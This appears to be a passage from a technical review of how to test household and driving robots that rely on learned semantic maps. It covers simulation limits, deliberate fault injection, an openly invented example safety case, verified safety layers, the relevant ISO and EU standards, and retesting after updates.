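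Recordings work well for scoring a map because the tester can run every new version on the same images. But they are a poor test of what the robot does with the map, because nothing in a recording reacts to the robot. *AETHER* (2026) tested four driving planners among recorded vehicles, and 39 to 47 per cent of episodes ended in a collision. In most of these, a recorded vehicle drove into the planner's car from behind after it had left the original car's path, so the planner was not at fault. When the simulated traffic could react, these rear-end collisions fell from 195 to 9 in 656 episodes, while the number of collisions that were the planner's fault didn't change significantly.

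Simulation also distorts test results. Some simulators give the planner the exact position of everything, even a pedestrian hidden behind a parked truck, so the scores are only an upper bound on performance with real sensors, as *Patronus* (2026) acknowledges. Others give the planner artificial images. In *RECAST* (2026), the same planner avoided collisions in 22.2 per cent of runs when one method drew the other vehicles and 63.0 per cent when another did. Simulated failure rates are therefore more useful for comparing two versions of a system than for predicting accidents.

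*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) looks at how to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones to estimate real performance. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, one such method reduces the number of real trials needed by at most a quarter, and only when simulated and real results agree closely.

In a closed-loop trial, the robot acts on its own map, and its movements determine what it sees next. A high completion rate in these trials can hide mistakes. *NavPatch* (2026) describes a robot that corrects its costmap with a vision-language model. It completed 43 of 50 trials but missed 42 corrections. Many of its map errors did no harm because they were away from the route, but a different route may cross them. In *A Semantic Autonomy Framework for VLM-Integrated Indoor Mobile Robots* (2026), the robots set off in 164 runs and missed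 their destination in only one, but the paper cautions that a robot can navigate perfectly to the wrong object.

Testers can also give the robot help that it won't have in a real home. In *SSTG-Nav* (Peng, Wang and Ma, 2026), a simulated robot could visit up to three candidate places for each object. It found the object in 97.5 per cent of 1,000 searches when the simulator's ground truth determined whether it should stop, but in 91.2 per cent when it had to decide for itself using fresh images and GPT-5.4.

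In supervised use, the robot works in real homes with somebody ready to stop it. When that person intervenes, nobody sees what would have happened next, so it is safer to count the intervention as a failure unless a replay shows otherwise. The test also depends on the supervisor, who may stop paying attention, as the operator in the Uber crash did.

A limited release finally provides a large number of tasks, but from only a few homes. Twenty homes with eight tasks a day produce 4,800 tasks in a month. If none fails and the tasks are independent, that is enough to show a failure rate below 0.1 per cent in those homes. But a hazard present in one home in ten, such as a glass coffee table, has a 12 per cent chance of being absent from all 20.

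### Inserting map errors on purpose

Testers can insert dangerous errors into a map, because waiting for them to occur is slow. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) describes a simple module that inserts faults into a racing car's software. It sits between two programs, neither of which needs modification, and passes every message on unchanged until the tester switches on a fault. In a household robot, a similar module could sit between the map and the planner. It could delete a glass, relabel a person as a sofa, shift a mug by 5 cm or keep an object that somebody has removed. Testers could then run each task with and without the error to see its effect.

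Peng and colleagues did this with a semantic map. They removed some of the correct labels and gave some places a false one, then measured how often a simulated robot's chosen destination was right:

| Correct labels removed, % | No false labels | 5% false labels | 15% false labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 84.0 |
| 10 | 97.0 | 89.8 | 80.5 |
| 25 | 90.7 | 82.8 | 75.2 |
| 50 | 76.3 | 70.0 | 68.0 |

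Adding false labels to 15 per cent of places reduced success more than removing a quarter of the correct labels did. This fits the earlier finding that a false positive ends a search while a miss only prolongs it. With both kinds of error present at those rates, also deleting half the places in the map lowered success to 60.2 per cent.

The experiment's 28,800 runs on 960 damaged maps all repeated the same 30 searches in two buildings, so the results are precise for those searches but only a rough guide to other buildings. The experiment also checked only whether the destination was right, so a path through a table would have counted as a success if it ended in the right place.

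Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, inserted errors between a simulated car's perception and its controls as the car crossed a junction without traffic lights. They ran 18,356 simulations, including 8,695 with only ordinary sensor noise as a comparison. The inserted errors tripled the odds of a collision, from roughly 1 per cent of runs to 4 per cent.

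| Inserted error | Odds of a collision, compared with ordinary noise |
|---|---|
| Vehicle missing | 5.20 times |
| Part of the view missing | 4.92 times |
| Everything rotated | 2.52 times |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 times |
| Information delayed | 1.81 times |
| Positions shifted | 1.46 times (could be chance) |

The averages combine errors with very different effects. Rotating the car's view 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.23, but rotating it to the left had no detectable effect. Errors about the first vehicle on the crossing road multiplied the odds by 6.09, while errors about the third vehicle were followed by fewer collisions than usual. Nascimento and colleagues attribute these differences to the layout of the one junction they tested, so the ranking of errors may be different at other junctions.

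Their results for distance are harder to interpret. The car's average closest distance to another vehicle fell from 8.62 to 7.02 m when errors were inserted. But the drop was 1.62 m when the probability of an error was 1 per cent and 1.52 m when it was 25 per cent. If the errors caused the whole drop, more of them should have caused a larger one, so some other difference between the runs with and without errors probably contributed. The collision results look sounder, since the odds of a collision rose steadily with the error rate and didn't change detectably at 5 per cent or below.

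Very short perception errors can cause a crash. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the perception system lost the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, and 27.3 per cent of runs ended in a collision. The crashes happened after the vehicle reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. Uber's software had a similar weakness in 2018, when it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it changed her label.

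For robot arms, *Enhanced Probabilistic Collision Detection for Motion Planning Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2025) measured the effect of errors in objects' estimated positions and orientations. When the planner ignored both, 29 per cent of its paths led to a collision in simulation. Allowing for position errors cut this to 9 per cent, and allowing for orientation errors as well cut it to 2 per cent. The planner's limit was 5 per cent, so a planner that allowed only for position errors would have exceeded it without detecting it.

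None of these driving or arm studies inserted a wrong label, such as "sofa" for a person, which is the error most specific to semantic maps. They also measure what happens once an error has occurred, not how often it occurs. A tester has to combine the two:

$$P(\text{harm})=\sum_e P(e)\,P(\text{harm}\mid e)$$

If recorded data show that the map omits 2 per cent of the glasses in the arm's way, and the arm hits 60 per cent of the glasses that testers delete from the map, these omissions will cause the arm to hit about 1.2 per cent of the glasses in its way.

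### A safety case for one indoor robot

A safety case is the argument that connects test results to the conclusion that a robot is safe enough for a stated use. It is needed because test results alone don't establish that conclusion. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured set of arguments, with evidence, that others can audit.

The table outlines a safety case for an invented wheeled, one-armed robot that fetches things at up to 0.5 m/s in flats where only adults live. The test results are also invented.

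| Hazard | Requirement on the map | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot drives into someone sitting on the floor | No label may remove a solid object from the costmap | Code review; 300 simulated approaches to a person labelled "curtain", no contact | The simulated people wore no dark clothing, which lidar detects badly |
| Arm knocks over a glass | The map contains at least 95% of glasses within reach | 60 different glasses in five positions each, none missed | Nearly 5% of glasses could still be invisible to the camera |
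| Robot brings the wrong medicine | The map may locate packets but not decide what is in them | 300 requests, 100 of them for absent medicines, no wrong packet handed over; the robot reads the name and the resident confirms it | Residents may confirm without looking |
| Robot falls down stairs | Stairs stay forbidden after every map update | 300 approaches with the stairs deleted from the map; a separate drop sensor stopped the robot each time | Dust may cover the sensor |

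The requirements address particular errors rather than average accuracy. Two of them require a decision to be made without the map, which is often easier than proving that using the map leads to good decisions.

The glass test had 300 trials, but they should count as only 60 because the test is meant to show whether the camera can detect other glasses. With 60 clean results, up to 4.9 per cent of glasses could still be invisible to the camera, so the robot only just meets its requirement. If the arm reaches past a glass in one task out of ten and hits half of those the camera can't see, it breaks a glass in at most $0.1\times 0.049\times 0.5$, or 0.24 per cent, of tasks. At eight tasks a day, that is at most one glass every seven weeks. A couple living alone might accept that rate, but it is too high for a nursery.

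Reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons why the conclusion may be wrong even though the evidence is true. For example, all 60 glasses may have come from the same shop, or the testers may have washed them, unlike the residents. A good safety case lists its known defeaters so that readers can judge the argument. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) adds, for robots at nuclear sites, that the case should limit its claims to specific parts of the system. For a household robot, this might mean claiming safety for where it drives and what the arm touches, but not for whether it finds the right book.

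Evidence from outside the robot is especially useful because it doesn't depend on the robot's map. The University of Hertfordshire tests a robot assistant in a house with sensors that monitor the rooms and the people in them, according to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026). A door sensor can confirm that a door is shut even when the robot's map is out of date.

### Statistics and process, or a simpler layer beneath

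Engineers disagree about whether evidence like this can ever be enough for learned perception. Some think it can, if developers specify what the model must do, collect representative data, test thoroughly, bring in independent reviewers and keep monitoring after release. AMLAS, a method for building a safety argument alongside a machine-learning model, follows this approach. Aviation does too. *GURU* (2026) explains that regulators' guidance and a standard in preparation place learned components inside a development process with independent verification. The strongest argument for this approach is that for many hazards, such as a fragile object or a closed lane, nobody can write a short, provable rule that recognises them.

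The other camp would let the learned system act only while a simpler, verified component supervises it, as Perception Simplex does with its separate lidar check. GURU's account of nuclear engineering supports this approach. Identical copies of a program share the same faults, so adding copies gives little protection, and the established defence is a second system of a different design.

A second layer also reduces the number of trials needed to show that the system is safe. Suppose the learned planner heads for an obstacle in fewer than 1 per cent of tasks, and the layer fails to stop it in fewer than 1 per cent of those cases. Both then fail in fewer than 0.01 per cent of tasks. Showing this directly would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, whereas testing the planner and the layer separately takes about 300 for each. But the layer has to be tested in cases where the planner is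 already heading for an obstacle. Testers will rarely have 300 real ones, so they insert errors instead, and the result depends on whether those resemble the planner's real errors. If the planner and the layer both measure the distance to the wall behind a glass tumbler instead of to the tumbler, the real chance that both fail is much higher.

The verified layer is also limited in scope, since the lidar check by Bansal and colleagues ignores labels and can't help where safety depends on them, as with medicines or coned-off lanes. For the process-based approach, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that AMLAS concentrates on development and doesn't fully cover systems that adapt after release, such as a map that keeps growing.

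For collisions with solid objects, the case for a verified safety layer is stronger than the case for relying on statistical testing, because a simple check exists and ruling out rare collisions through testing would take too many trials. Often no verified layer is available for hazards that depend on what an object is, so developers have to rely on statistics, ask a person to confirm, or not use the robot for the task.

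### What the standards require

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough, as *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. A camera system that labels a half-hidden pedestrian as a tree has not malfunctioned, so ISO 21448 applies. Developers must look for such gaps and the conditions that trigger them. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) gives hidden objects, clutter and narrow passages as examples. Developers must also set up a process for monitoring vehicles in use, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025).

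ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), published in December 2024, is specifically about AI in production road vehicles other than mopeds. It describes safety-related properties that a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. The draft includes sections on metrics and thresholds, system architecture and data. It covers machine learning in general rather than particular methods. A Serbian standards catalogue lists the specification as being at stage 90.92 since 10 February 2026, which means that ISO intends to revise it.

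UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but lets the manufacturer choose the methods. Its third edition dates from 2023, according to the references in *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026).

The two main robot standards cover robots in different settings. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and ISO (2025) published the current edition of its second part, on robot cells and their installation, in February 2025. *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety* reports that this revision, the first major one since 2011, spells out functional safety requirements that the old edition only implied. These requirements specify how reliably a protective function, such as an emergency stop, must work. The first part excludes household products and service robots that the public can approach, although ANSI, the American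 standards institute, notes that its principles can be useful for them.

ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, covers household robots. Its 2014 edition was written for personal care robots, and BSI, the British standards body, says the market has since divided into many types of robot with different hazards. ISO lists the new edition as a final draft in the approval phase, so a buyer should check whether it has replaced the old one. The published summary mentions physical contact with people and functional safety, but not learned perception. ISO also has a working draft of requirements common to service and industrial robots.

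The EU's Machinery Regulation applies to machines placed on the market from 20 January 2027, according to BAuA's *The new European Machinery Regulation*. An outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", according to a European Parliament summary. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that, since 27 July 2026, an amendment has moved the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act into this regulation.

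It is unclear which robots count as self-evolving. Intertek (2025) argues that the term also covers models that stopped learning before release, which would bring most learned safety functions under outside assessment. Intertek is a testing company and would gain from that reading. Semantic maps make the question harder because the map keeps changing even when the model that builds it doesn't. A robot that adds new hazards and their clearances to its own list, as CoSMO does, seems more clearly self-evolving than one that only records where objects are.

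The published scopes and summaries of these documents don't mention maps with an open vocabulary. The closest related work, *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), examined the use of language models in vehicles and found the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete. Until a standard covers the subject, a manufacturer can keep the open vocabulary out of the safety argument. Residents can still search for anything, but the robot sets its clearances using a short, tested list of categories and gives every object outside the list the largest clearance.

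### When something changes after approval

Test results apply only to the system as tested. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) says the EU regulation requires people who modify a machine after its sale to assess the risk. In a system that uses a semantic map, seemingly minor changes can invalidate a lot of evidence.

| Change | Evidence it can invalidate | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New vision-language model | Stored embeddings, thresholds, calibration and search results | Rebuild the map, then repeat everything from the recorded data onwards |
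| New label | Any score that depends on the other labels | Searches for the new object and for things that resemble it |
| New site | Error rates, since objects, light and layout differ | A labelled survey of the site and closed-loop trials there |
| Camera moved or replaced | Detection rates and measured positions | Recorded data from the new position, then closed-loop trials |

A new model usually can't use a map built with the old one, because the two models give the same mug different embeddings. The effect of other changes can depend on the model. When Peng and colleagues widened the camera's view from 90 to 120 degrees, success with GPT-5.4 rose from 96.7 to 100 per cent over 30 searches, but with MiMo-v2.5 it fell from 90 to 63.3 per cent. In Arkhangelskiy's tests, one robot policy completed 57.8 per cent of its work when the camera and the destination box were on the same side of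 the table, and 35.6 per cent when they were on opposite sides.

An update can raise the average score while breaking tasks that used to work. When Peng and colleagues improved how their map combines several views, success over 1,000 searches rose from 92.0 to 92.6 per cent. The update fixed 28 searches that had failed, but 22 that had succeeded now failed. Even one of those new failures could outweigh the gain if the search was for something like an inhaler. Testers should therefore compare versions task by task and examine every new failure. If an update breaks 1 per cent of tasks, testers need to run about 300 tasks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the failures it caused.

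Some changes happen without the developer's knowledge. Peng and colleagues used models hosted on other companies' servers, and point out that they don't control the models' weights or future behaviour. A robot maker that relies on such a model can ask for a fixed version and send the same hundred test images to the server every morning. A clear change in the answers is a reason to suspend any function whose safety depends on that model.

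### Restricting where and when the robot operates

If the evidence doesn't support the intended use, the developer can limit the system to uses that the evidence does support. The quickest remedy is often to narrow the operational design domain, the set of places and conditions in which the system may operate, as Waymo did when it stopped driving on freeways.

Restricting where a robot works can lower its failure rate and reduce the testing it needs. Suppose a household robot does 1,000 tasks a month and fails in ten, and eight of those failures happen during the 200 tasks in the kitchen. Keeping it out of the kitchen lowers its failure rate from 1 per cent to 0.25 per cent. *Re-imagining ISO 26262* reports results separately for each part of the operational design domain, so good results in easy conditions don't hide failures in hard ones. Each part then needs its own trials. Five rooms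 in daylight and lamplight make ten combinations, and showing a failure rate below 0.1 per cent in every one takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A robot that works in only two rooms, during the day, needs about 6,000.

This restriction removes a fifth of the robot's work, perhaps the most useful fifth. Someone who bought the robot because they have difficulty walking now has to fetch their own glass of water, and may fall while doing so. The safety case should include that risk, even though such a fall would not appear in the robot's accident record. Restrictions also fail when residents carry knives and glasses into the living room, where the robot will encounter them even if it was never tested with them.

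A restriction works only if something enforces it, and the map is a poor choice for enforcing it. To follow "only when no children are present", the robot must recognise every child, including one under a blanket. A light sensor is enough to enforce "only in daylight", a speed limiter "below 0.3 m/s", and a scale "nothing heavier than 500 g". A closed kitchen door keeps the robot out even if its map labels the kitchen as a study.
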